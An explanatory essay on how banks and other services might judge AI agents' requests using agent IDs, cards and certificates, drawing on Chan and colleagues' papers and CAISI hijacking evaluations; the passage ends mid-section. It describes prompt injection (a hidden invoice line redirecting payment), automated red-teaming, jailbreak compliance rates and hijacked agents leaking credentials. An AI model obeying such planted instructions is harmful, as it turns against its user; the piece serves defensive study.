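# Documenting the System Behind an AI Agent So That Others Can Decide Whether to Accept Its Requests

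## How an agent's request reaches a service, and what the service can see

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as calling external services, with little supervision. Agents book flights, edit code and pay bills, usually through services that someone else runs, such as an airline's site, a code host or a bank. The operator of such a service, called the tool provider, has to decide whether to act on an agent's request.

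Tool providers have mostly decided whether to accept a request by checking whose account it comes from. Agents complicate this because an honest account holder may be using software that is easy to trick. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested that providers could also look at the system underneath the agent, including its test results, the incidents it has been part of, its components and how its developers trained it. A provider might then reject agents that do not meet "certain security standards". Gating means making acceptance of a request depend on such evidence. A provider can gate only on the evidence it has when the request arrives, and at present it has little.

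### One payment, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small company gives an agent an invoice for 500 dollars and asks the agent to pay it. She is the user, and the company that runs the agent for her is the deployer. The deployer may have got the agent's trained model, called the base model, from another firm, as Microsoft did with the OpenAI models in its products. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and access to tools. The bank's transfer service is the tool provider.

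The base model has no connection to the bank. It produces output, and the deployer's software does the rest. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, breaks the exchange into five steps, which for the invoice would go roughly like this:

1. The deployer's software sends the model the bookkeeper's request, along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of arguments.
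2. The model returns a tool call. This consists of the name of a tool (say, "send payment") and values for its arguments, written in a structured text format called JSON.
3. The deployer's own code executes the call. Only here does anything go to the bank.
4. The software passes the bank's response back to the model.
5. The model writes a reply to the bookkeeper, or returns another tool call, and the cycle repeats.

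Paying an invoice probably takes a few rounds, one to find the supplier among the saved payees and another to send the money. OpenAI advises programmers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already holds, so the account number and the secret key to the account can stay in the deployer's code, where the model need never handle them. The bank receives a message from an ordinary program, in the same form that a ten-year-old payroll script could send.

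Mercury, a company that offers business accounts, documents how its transfer service handles payment requests from programs. (In *API access with every account*, Mercury describes itself as a fintech company, not a bank; partner banks provide the banking services.) *Send Money* describes two routes for these payments. On the direct route, Mercury sends the money immediately and does not run the customer's approval rules. The request must carry a token, a secret string that works like a password, and must come from a network address that the customer has registered in advance. *API Token Security Policies* explains that the address list protects the customer if the token leaks. On the other route, Mercury holds the payment until an authorised person approves it in the dashboard, and the person who created the token cannot approve it.

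If the bookkeeper's deployer uses the direct route, Mercury checks the token, the address and, by default, whether the customer has already sent the same payment in the past 24 hours. If these checks pass, the 500 dollars leave the account. The checks would give the same result if the agent had misread the amount, or if the deployer had switched to a cheaper base model that morning.

### What the bank sees and what it does not

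Open Banking, the British standard through which outside companies reach customers' bank accounts, gives a fuller list of what can accompany a request. Every request must carry an authorisation credential. The outside company may add the customer's network address, the time the customer last logged in, and a short description of the customer's browser or app. Some requests also carry a digital signature, but the list has no field for an AI model.

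A bank infers that the customer is present if the outside company supplies the customer's network address, and the standard acknowledges that banks must rely on that company's assertion. This matters more for agents than for the apps the standard's drafters had in mind, because an agent might pay invoices at three in the morning while the bookkeeper sleeps. The bank would learn that the bookkeeper was absent only if the deployer filled in the address field honestly.

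Services that expect agents may get a little more information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Under its July revision, each request carries the name and version of the client program. In the example that accompanies the revision, the client is "my-app", version 1.0. This information helps with finding faults, but it is weak evidence of what sent the request, because the client fills in the field itself, another program could copy the name, and an application's name does not identify the model inside it. Request signing, which some services now use to screen agents, addresses the copying but does not identify the model.

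The account key is also weak evidence of who or what is calling. *Restricted API keys*, from the payments company Stripe, warns customers that any "person, agent, or system" holding their secret key can do anything in the account. Mercury similarly describes its tokens as giving access "just like a real user". Stripe's *Treasury for agents* covers separate keys that the company has introduced for AI applications that need lasting access of their own. Such a key marks the caller as an AI application, but it does not identify the model, because the same setup works for several competing products.

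Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, found similar gaps in the other usual identifiers. Network addresses change, and different users may share one. An OAuth token (a credential a customer grants to an application instead of a password) works at a single service, so it cannot connect an agent's activity at a bank with its activity at a shop. It also cannot connect an agent with the sub-agents it starts to handle parts of a task.

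A deployer can generally see all of its agent's outputs, as Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2024, while a tool provider sees only those that concern its own service. The bank receives an instruction to pay 500 dollars to a certain payee, but not the model's name, the email that contained the invoice, the web pages the agent read beforehand or the deployer's instructions to the model. It also has no record of how the agent did in tests or whether similar agents have caused trouble elsewhere.

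This matters most in the case of prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material an agent reads are meant to make it act against its user. The invoice might contain a line in tiny white type that reads, in effect, "the supplier's bank details have changed, pay this account instead". The model receives the bookkeeper's request and the text of the invoice together, and it may treat the planted line as an instruction. This is called agent hijacking. In 2025 Chan and colleagues gave the example of an attacker who uses prompt injection to drain a user's bank account. Nothing looks wrong to the bank, because the request does come from the customer's own agent, with a valid token and a network address that is on the list.

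### The system, the instance and the user

People who ask whether "the agent" is safe tend to conflate the underlying system, the instance and the user. The underlying system is the base model plus the components and training that went into it, and every agent built on the system shares them. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history, tools and permissions. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the running copies of a program on a computer, which an operating system tracks individually. The user is the person or organisation that gives the instance its instructions.

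Two instances of one system can behave differently. Suppose the bookkeeper's instance reads invoices only from a folder that her colleagues fill, and its instructions require it to show her each payment before making it. Another customer of the same deployer connects the agent to an open email inbox and tells it to pay every invoice that arrives. Both instances use the same base model, with the same test results, but a stranger can put text in front of the second one by sending an email. Earlier conversations or a mistake in a memory file can also make two instances behave differently, even if nobody has changed a setting.

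A tool provider can use evidence about the underlying system for a very large number of instances after a single round of testing, which can be finished before any request arrives. But this evidence cannot capture what a deployer or user adds later, which is why the 2024 paper argued for information about agents in use as well as tests before release. Evidence about the instance is closer to the actual request, but somebody has to collect it again for each instance, and it may expose what the user is doing. Banks already have evidence about the user, which mainly helps them work out whom to hold responsible. It would not have caught the doctored invoice, because the bookkeeper did nothing wrong.

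### What a provider can do with a request

A provider can simply accept the request, as Mercury does on its direct route once the token and the address check out.

A service can accept an agent's requests with limits. Mercury's *Getting Started* describes tokens that can only read data, tokens that can also send payments, and custom tokens limited to the actions the customer selects. If a token has wider permissions than its holder uses over 45 days, Mercury automatically reduces them. Stripe's restricted keys work similarly. Services can also limit time and volume. Stripe ends an agent's OAuth session 14 days after the customer first authorised it, and the Open Banking standard lets banks slow down a company that sends too many requests.

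A service can ask a human to confirm a request, and financial companies that accept requests from agents currently rely on this heavily. Through Mercury's connection for AI tools, an agent can create a payment request but cannot approve it, so no money moves until someone approves the payment in Mercury itself. By default, a person also reviews any Stripe action that moves real money. But confirmation does not prevent every harm. If the user has permission to approve staff reimbursements, Mercury lets the user's AI tool approve them too, and the payout follows with no separate check. Mercury's *Security best practices* warns that the approval step does not protect against an injected instruction to leak account data. Overly trusting users can also approve harmful actions, which Google Cloud, in *AI security and safety*, names as the main risk of this arrangement.

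Finally, the provider can refuse the request. Open Banking already has a standard response for requests that violate a security policy, and a bank could presumably return it to an agent it did not trust. But the bank lacks the information it would need to set such a policy.

At Mercury and Stripe, the answer depends on the account, the permissions and the route. A carefully tested agent and a careless one with the same permissions get the same treatment. Gating is attractive because a provider could treat them differently, for instance by letting the carefully tested agent pay small invoices without human approval.

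### Two meanings of "security standard"

To do that, the provider needs a standard for both the agent and the evidence about it. The provider must decide how well the agent has to resist attack, and in what conditions. It must also decide what evidence to accept, considering who produced it, how recently, whether anyone could have altered it, and whether it concerns the agent sending the request.

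The usual measure for the demand on the agent is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that succeed in a given test. If testers plant hidden instructions in 40 tasks and the agent follows them in 8, the rate is 20 percent. This rate applies only to those attacks and tasks and that version of the agent. A cleverer attacker or different tools could change it.

A bank might accept only agents with a rate below 5 percent on a named test. If it takes the deployer's word for the result, the threshold accomplishes very little, because the deployer of a bad agent can report any figure it likes. A bank could also demand strong proof of where a test report came from but never decide what result is good enough. How strict a service is about the proof and the result should depend on the stakes, and very few services would need either to give out a weather forecast.

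Three tools from ordinary computer security help with the demand on the evidence. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice changing even one character gives a different one. If a test report includes the hash of the model file tested, anyone with a copy of the file can check that it is the same model. A bank does not normally have a copy, so the hash alone does not help it much.

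A digital signature lets a recipient check who signed a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the message to produce the signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. In Open Banking, the outside company signs the body of its payment request and the bank verifies the signature, so the company cannot easily deny later that it sent the request. A signature does not show that the content is true, so a deployer could still sign a false test result.

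A certificate is a signed claim by a named issuer that can expire or be withdrawn. The padlock in a web browser, for example, relies on a certificate that verifies who controls a site's address, but not that the site is honest. Chan and colleagues imagine certificates for agents that cover, for example, which tools an agent can access, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive information. They advise issuers to claim only what can feasibly be known with current science, which would rule out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule. Issuers need to be able to withdraw certificates because a claim about an agent's future behaviour can become outdated the longer the agent runs.

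Anyone who relies on a certificate has to check both the claim in it and that it belongs to the agent at the other end of the connection. The second check is easy to forget, but without it a deployer could pay for a thorough test of an expensive model, get a genuine certificate, and then answer the bookkeeper's requests with a cheaper, untested model.

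## The 2024 proposal for an agent card

Only a small part of *Visibility into AI Agents* is about refusing agents. Chan and colleagues worried mainly that nobody would know who was using agents, where, how and for what. They considered identifiers on an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and logs kept by the deployer or the tool provider. They did not recommend adopting these measures right away and took no position on whether governments should require them.

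A deployer could attach an agent card to an identifier as an extra. The 2024 proposal describes the card in about a page and a short appendix, so it is closer to a sketch than a specification.

### What goes on the card

An identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which agent. For a request to a service, the suggested identifier is a simple header, a labelled line of text sent with a web request. Whoever designs the identifier has to choose which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is. In the bookkeeper's case, the deployer might attach one to the payment but not to the search for the supplier, and might show it to the bank, the supplier or both. An identifier that only marked the sender as an agent would let the bank count the payments that agents make, while a unique one would let it trace a bad payment to a particular agent.

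Neither version would help the bank judge the agent. For that the authors propose the agent card, a name they took from earlier ways of documenting AI systems. It could hold information about:

- the underlying system, meaning its evaluations, incidents, dependencies (the components behind it) and training;
- the specific instance, such as who or what started it, its tools, scaffold, permissions and goals, and the sector it works in;
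- the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computers.

The proposal suggests that regulators could use the information about instances to see how widely people use agents and for what, and that the information about people and companies would help establish whom to hold accountable. The information about the underlying system is for anyone who deals with the agent, and the remark about "security standards" belongs to this part.

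A bank would probably also want to read about the instance, since the bookkeeper's agent and the one connected to an open inbox would have the same entries for the underlying system.

The appendix has a more detailed list of what a card might contain, and it does not quite match the main text:

| Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|
| Results of evaluations | Tests of the system's agency and of its generality |
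| Previous incidents | "Red flags", such as previous incidents or the results of dangerous-capability and alignment tests |
| Dependencies | Dependencies, such as whether the agent is a fine-tuned variant of another model |
| Training methods and data | (absent) |

The appendix omits training without explanation, perhaps by accident. In any case, a bank could probably do little with a description of training methods unless someone had already shown that agents trained in a certain way are safer.

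The tests in the appendix are also an odd fit for gating. Agency here means how far a system acts directly in the world, towards long-term goals, with little human involvement. A high score might persuade a bank to ask for human confirmation more often. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do to a given standard, and it does not obviously count for or against an agent trying to pay an invoice. Dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that could do serious harm, and alignment tests look for behaviour that the system's developers or users do not intend. Both kinds of test seem more useful as warnings. But none of the items is plainly a test of how well an agent resists attack, which a provider with a security standard would presumably look for first.

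### The benchmark behind "security standards"

The only hint about what the standards might be is a citation to a benchmark from Meta, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023). It tested how often seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families write insecure code, and how often they help when asked to assist with a cyberattack.

For the code test, the researchers built a detector with 189 rules that recognise 50 insecure programming habits across eight languages. One such habit in C is using the function strcpy, which copies text without checking that there is room for it. They ran the detector over open-source software to find real examples, then turned each one into a test. In one version, the model has to continue from the ten lines before the insecure line. In the other, it gets a written instruction to produce similar code. The detector then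 checks what the model wrote.

On average, the models produced insecure code 30 percent of the time. The researchers also checked 50 outputs per language by hand and found that the detector was right 96 percent of the time when it flagged code as insecure, but caught only 79 percent of the insecure code. If those rates hold for the whole test, the true figure is closer to 36 percent.

The cyberattack test used 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Security professionals wrote fragments of sentences, software combined them into requests, and a language model made the requests more varied. A typical request is for a script that scans a network for machines an attacker could take over. The researchers collected three answers to each prompt, filtered out refusals, and had two other language models judge whether the remaining answers would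 help an attacker. The tested models complied with 53 percent of requests on average (the paper also gives 52 percent in one place).

The models that were better at coding did worse on both tests. For insecure code, Bhatt and colleagues speculate that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure ones.

These results are only partly relevant to how an agent will behave towards a service. The insecure-code result has some relevance for a code host that accepts contributions from agents. But the detector works on the code itself, and Meta has published it, so the host could scan each contribution without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. The cyberattack result is relevant to a different worry, that a malicious user might direct an agent against the service. A model that refuses such requests is probably somewhat safer for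 the service, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers put single questions to models that had no tools and no live service to act on. The researchers also acknowledge that a model might help with an attack without recognising it if the attacker split the work into steps that look harmless one at a time.

The benchmark does not test for the main danger to the bank. In the doctored invoice example, the bookkeeper is honest and the harmful instruction arrives in a document. Because a request to pay a supplier's new account does not look like a cyberattack, a model that refused all 1,000 prompts might still follow it. CyberSecEval's first release contained no test of this kind, but the family has since grown. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, covers three releases up to August 2024 and lists prompt injection among the family's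 subjects.

The benchmark also has no pass mark. Bhatt and colleagues offered it to developers as a way to find and fix weaknesses, and a provider that wanted to use it to screen agents would have to choose its own threshold. A service that admitted only agents with low rates of insecure code might favour the least competent ones because, as the researchers point out, a model that writes unusable code may do well on the insecurity measure. They scored code quality alongside it for this reason.

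Chan and colleagues probably cited this test as an example of the general sort they had in mind, and few tests of agents' security existed at the time. But anyone who wants to put their example into practice first has to find a more suitable test.

### Four conditions for trusting an ID

Even if a suitable test exists and its result is on the card, the bank still has to decide whether to believe it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) took up this question in *IDs for AI Systems*, a few months after the first paper. Their "ID" contains an identifier and any further information about an agent, which they call attributes, so it covers roughly what the identifier and agent card do together. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which an airline or regulator can use to look up that plane's maintenance and accident history.

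The comparison raises the question of whose history the ID should contain. A card that reports two incidents could be referring to:

- this instance;
- all instances with some feature in common, such as harmful instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model);
- one user's instances;
- incidents of a certain type, such as those that involved hospitals and one dated version of GPT-4;
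- everything that version did;
- every version of GPT-4.

A bank would learn little from the narrowest level, since a new instance has no history. The broadest level would include many reports unrelated to payments, some of them about versions that nobody uses any more. Reports of payment incidents with the current version would probably be most useful, but somebody would have to sort the reports by version and type of task.

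Chan and colleagues suggest a two-part identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance. Every instance of a system shares the first part, which should change if the model changes or a customer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data). A bank that tracked the first part would notice if the bookkeeper's deployer had switched to a cheaper model, provided the deployer followed the rule.

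A receiver can trust an ID only if four things are true. An attacker can exploit the failure of the first three, and the authors name an existing technology that could help with each:

| Condition | Attack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The ID arrives as its author wrote it | Tampering: someone alters it on the way | An encrypted connection, as on ordinary secure websites |
| The claimed author really wrote it | ID spoofing: someone invents an ID and puts a trusted name on it | A digital signature |
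| The ID belongs to the instance that sent the request | Instance spoofing: someone uses a genuine ID for another agent | A cryptographic link between the ID and each output |
| The receiver trusts the author | None named | None offered |

The first two defences are routine, but the third is harder. For that one, the proposal draws on C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements about origin to images and other content. A deployer could bind an ID to an agent's outputs in the same way.

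These defences mostly protect against outsiders. In the earlier example, the deployer pays for a thorough test of an expensive model and then answers the bookkeeper with a cheap one. If the deployer wrote the ID, nobody has altered it, the signature is genuine, and the deployer has bound it to the cheap model's output, so the bank would see nothing wrong. Only the fourth condition has failed, and the proposal does not address that one because of limited space and the difficulty of the social questions involved. If a testing laboratory wrote the ID instead, the deployer's trick would count as instance spoofing, but the laboratory would need some way of knowing which model was running at the moment of the request.

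The authors call the four conditions necessary but not sufficient, and they also leave accuracy out of scope. Even if all four hold, the information may be wrong because its author made an honest mistake. The authors point out that by April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the system card, the document in which it describes the model's tests and risks. A deployer that linked to the card would have passed on genuine information from the right author about a model that had since changed. The authors suggest regular audits as a remedy.

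### When to refuse

In the second paper, Chan and colleagues admit that "it remains unclear what information would justify rejecting an interaction with an AI system." They add that people could misread the information on an ID, since it is difficult to tell whether a test result will hold in other conditions. Their earlier paper had treated refusal as something a tool provider might reasonably do, without stating what would justify it.

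This may partly explain why their practical advice is cautious. They recommend limited experiments in settings where an agent can have a large effect, such as financial transactions and contact with real people. Services could cap the number of requests from agents without IDs, but should still serve them. Otherwise, they worry, users who run agents themselves, without a deployer, could lose access to services or have to switch to a deployer they would not have chosen. They also raise objections about privacy and the power that an ID system could give to a few companies.

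The advice is not entirely consistent, because the paper also suggests that a service could require an ID for large transactions and that a telephone company could require one before letting an agent make calls. One way to reconcile these suggestions is to keep general access open and require IDs only for a short list of risky actions. An agent without an ID could then look up the bookkeeper's balance more slowly, and perhaps pay a small invoice, but could not move 50,000 dollars.

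In his summary of the visibility paper, Chan mentions another option short of refusal, taking extra precautions and checking the agent's outputs. This fits the evidence better than an outright ban. A bank may not know how bad a test result has to be before it should turn an agent away, but it can still respond to a poor result by asking the bookkeeper to confirm the payment.

Refusal could also fail to keep agents out. Chan and colleagues recognise that an agent that cannot use the bank's programming interface might log in to the ordinary website and click through it like a person. They suggest better methods for detecting disguised agents, or requiring proof of human identity for risky actions, but note that agents might fake the proof. They also describe an approach that turns no one away, in which courts and regulators could consider whether a user had adopted the visibility measures when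 deciding how far the user is liable for harm. A small firm could then run an agent without an identifier, but at greater legal risk.

For people who run their own agents, both 2024 papers point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates free and automatically. A similar service might solve the problem of getting an ID. It would help less with the agent card, because a program can check that someone controls a web address, but testing an agent's resistance to attack takes much more work and would have to cover any changes the user had made.

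### Making, checking and revoking claims

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues moved the claims about an agent into separate certificates that the agent's ID could carry. This helps with one weakness of the card, because the claims no longer need to come from a single author. A deployer could state which tools the agent has, and an outside auditor could vouch for its behaviour.

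The proposal discusses several sources for the claims and describes problems with each. Developers, deployers and users could vouch for their own agents, but the other party may have no way to check what they say. An auditor could examine companies instead of agents, for instance by confirming that a cloud provider runs only agents that have passed certain safety tests. That would accomplish little if many users modify agents and run them on their own. An auditor could also measure what an agent can do after such modifications. This would probably require reading the log of the agent's behaviour, and the proposal describes doing so without compromising the user's privacy as an unsolved problem.

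The proposal also gives an example in which no certificate is needed. Someone who receives code from a software-engineering agent may not know how reliable the agent is, but can run a program to check that the code is correct. Where such a check is possible, a provider has less need for evidence about the underlying system. Payments are harder to check, because the bank can confirm that the account exists and that the amount is within the limit, but cannot easily tell whether the bookkeeper meant to pay that account.

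A scenario in the earlier ID paper comes closer to solving the invoice problem. While the agent is running, a trusted third party reads its interaction history to look for injected instructions. If it finds none, it adds a certificate to the agent's ID, and the other party goes ahead. In the bookkeeper's case, the third party might spot the planted line before the money left, but it would also see everything else the agent had read, including whatever else was in the folder of invoices. Chan and colleagues suggest that an auditor could avoid reading the history by running behavioural tests on the live agent instead. In their 2025 paper, they add that if an auditor certifies afterwards that someone hijacked the agent, the user would have a better case for reversing the payment.

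The 2024 proposal leaves largely open the question of when an issuer should revoke a certificate. The only trigger it names is the ageing of claims about future behaviour. A change of model is an obvious second trigger. The discovery of a new attack is probably another, since it could invalidate a good result from the previous month even if the agent had not changed. A bank would then need to check for revocation at each payment, not only when it first accepted the agent.

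The authors also ask who should make the claims and how the receiver can verify that a certificate belongs to the instance it is dealing with. The last question is the third condition from the ID paper, so they still regarded it as open a year later. They warn that certificates could create a false sense of security where meaningful guarantees are technically impossible. They also warn that certifiers can be incompetent or captured by the companies they certify, as the history of the website-privacy certifier TRUSTe suggests.

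The card's incident entry has a similar gap, because it can list only incidents that somebody has reported. According to Chan and colleagues, existing systems for reporting AI incidents accept reports only from humans, and governments and companies are not committed to responding. They propose that agents could report other agents, with some way to filter out false reports. They also suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, because companies may fear that reports will harm their reputations. Confidentiality would probably bring in more reports, but a bank could not use a report it was not allowed to see.

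Chan's shorter pieces on agent infrastructure focus on identifying agents. *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure* proposes that websites could use their existing anti-bot software to block every agent without a valid ID, which is much stricter than the 2024 advice. Chan's example of what an ID would contain is whether a real person has authorised the agent, and the ID is meant to leave an audit trail to someone accountable. He calls enforcement an open question. *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* suggests that platforms could block agents that do not follow identification protocols, to deal with impersonation and spam. Chan expects that private companies could build most of what this requires. Under such a rule, a bank would know whom to hold responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent was easy to hijack.

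## Evaluation results: the US government's test of how easily agents are hijacked

To test for the weakness that the doctored invoice exploits, researchers can plant instructions in the material an agent reads and count how often it follows them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs tests like this for the US government. A bank that wanted a number for the evaluation entry on an agent card could reasonably start with these tests, because CAISI does not sell models and its tests cover hijacking, which CyberSecEval's first release did not.

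### How a hijacking test works

In an earlier experiment, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo has four simulated settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with its own simulated tools. The agents ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had done best against AgentDojo's attacks.

The centre has since built a private test, HijackEval, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers hide an attack in one of these and check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, in part or in full. Four attacker tasks and three hiding places make twelve combinations.

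The attacks come from two sources, one of which is a set of 31 that the testers collected and that anyone can find online. For each model and each combination, the testers imitate an attacker who practises first by trying the attacks on one set of scenarios and keeping the one that works best. They then report how it does on a separate set, because an attack that was merely lucky on the first set would otherwise look stronger than it is.

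The testers also have a program that searches for new attacks tailored to a single model, trying one candidate after another. This is called automated red-teaming, where red-teaming means testing by deliberate attack. It is slower, and in the GLM-5.2 assessment the testers used it on only one attacker task and one hiding place, with five separate searches per model. After each try, they recorded how well the best attack so far was working.

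In its 2026 assessments, CAISI deliberately used a plain scaffold, the standard agent from Inspect, which is a test program from the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent runs in a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Using one scaffold for every model makes the models easier to compare, but it also means that the assessments did not test the product the bookkeeper uses.

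### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its best-known hijacking result on 30 September 2025, in an evaluation that compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic). DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

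Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login credentials.

A bank cannot work out from a ratio how often either agent fails, but trade-press accounts of the full evaluation give some individual rates. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that agents on R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model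 did so in none. These second-hand figures cover different models and attacker tasks, so they cannot be combined into one rate, but they suggest that some of the DeepSeek agents failed a large share of the time.

The evaluation also covered jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. This would matter to a bank worried about criminals using their own agents, but it has little bearing on the bookkeeper's case.

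The centre warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. It also said that including a model did not imply that the model was better than any other. The centre ran the evaluation to carry out an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan to study Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". A sceptical reader could therefore wonder whether the centre was free to report that a Chinese model had done well.

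### Newer figures, and how far they compare

The centre did report something close to that in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI found that none of the 31 public attacks hijacked it. In the automated search, hijacking GLM-5.2 took more tries than hijacking the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" than other open-weight models.

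A bank that had reacted to the 2025 result by refusing every agent built on a Chinese model would also have refused agents built on GLM-5.2. A bank that decided based on test results could tell GLM-5.2 apart from R1-0528, even though both models are Chinese.

Not every evaluation of a new model includes a hijacking test. CAISI's (2026) spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not hijacking. Developers do not always publish such results themselves. Z.ai had published none on agent security for GLM-5.2, so an agent card that relied on the developer's own figures would have had to leave that entry blank.

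CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Some agents used tools, some wrote code and some operated a computer. Contestants looked for attacks that would make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. A hidden attack is worse for the bookkeeper, who would read "invoice paid" and not look into it further.

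The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3 percent) succeeded. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are from 2025, and the July 2026 assessment includes later ones, up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CAISI notes that more capable models were not consistently more resistant, so a bank could not use general ability in place of a security test.

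| Test | Attacker | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, DeepSeek, 2025 | Instructions planted in simulated tasks | How often agents followed them | R1-0528 agents 12 times more likely than US frontier models |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, public attacks | The best of 31 published attacks for each combination | Share of scenarios hijacked | None for GLM-5.2 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, automated search | A program that tailors attacks to the model | Success of the best attack after each try | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed US ones |
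| Gray Swan competition | 464 people | Share of all attempts that succeeded | 0.5 to 8.5 percent across 13 models |

The rates from the competition and HijackEval are not directly comparable. The competition's rate includes every contestant's failed attempts, while HijackEval's covers only the attack that had already done best, so the same model would probably look safer in the competition. Contestants also had a harder goal because they had to hide the result, which should lower the competition's rate further. A deployer that advertised "0.5 percent" next to a rival's "4 percent" might be comparing rates measured in different ways. Comparisons within a single test are much fairer, so the 12-fold ratio is more informative about the models than any one of the rates in the press.

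### What a success rate costs the bank

Besides a well-measured rate, the bank needs to know how often attacks happen and how much each one costs before it can decide whether to accept an agent. All the figures in the following calculation are illustrative.

Suppose that a share *q* of agents' requests follow an attempted attack, that a share *p* of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the bank *L*. The expected loss per request is

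*q* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose *q* is 0.001, so one request in a thousand follows an attack, and *L* is $2,000. An agent with *p* = 0.05 costs the bank 0.001 × 0.05 × 2,000 = $0.10 per request. An agent with *p* = 0.60, which is 12 times as likely to be hijacked, costs $1.20.

If each request is worth $0.50 to the bank, the bank breaks even when the expected loss is also $0.50, so the highest acceptable *p* is 0.50 ÷ (0.001 × 2,000) = 0.25. The bank would accept the first agent and reject the second. It needs the rates as well as the ratio, because rates of 0.5 and 6 percent also differ by a factor of 12, and the bank should accept both of those agents.

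The limit moves with the stakes. If *q* is higher, because attackers have become more active, it falls again:

| Loss per success (*L*) | Highest acceptable *p* if *q* = 0.001 | Highest acceptable *p* if *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| $2,000 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| $10,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| $50,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

If there are few attacks and each successful one loses $500, the bank could accept an agent that fell for every attack. If the loss is $50,000, the agent could fall for at most 1 percent of them. Taken at face value, the competition's rates would put Opus 4.5 under that limit and Gemini 2.5 Pro well over it, although both would pass easily at $2,000. So a bank that capped the size of agents' payments could accept many more agents without learning anything new about them.

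The calculation also shows when to ask a human. Suppose the bookkeeper catches nine in ten hijacked payments when the bank asks her to confirm them, and each confirmation costs $0.20 in time and annoyance. For the agent with *p* = 0.60, the expected loss falls from $1.20 to $0.12, so the total cost is $0.32 and the request is worth accepting again. If she clicks "approve" without looking, the expected loss stays at $1.20 and the confirmation adds $0.20.

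The weak point of the formula is *q*. A bank could estimate it from fraud records, but the estimate might not stay accurate, because attackers can choose their targets. If one agent is known to be easy to hijack, attackers will probably concentrate on its users, and *q* for that agent will rise. Raising the payment limit could also increase *q*.

Average success rates also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time and the attacker makes 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. At the 0.5 percent rate for Opus 4.5, it would still be about 39 percent. Real tries are not fully independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, and one who keeps sending the same text may do worse. Somebody who can send invoices by email can try 100 times with little effort, so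 a bank would want to notice repeated attempts instead of judging each request in isolation.

Even if an agent never fails in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time. To check a limit of 0.1 percent, the bank would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. More trials of the same attacks would not show how the agent handles a new one.

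### Does the model's score carry over to the agent?

The bank's *p* is for the bookkeeper's agent as it reads her invoices and faces attacks from whoever is targeting her. The published rates are mostly for a model in a plain scaffold, so they can differ from *p* for several reasons.

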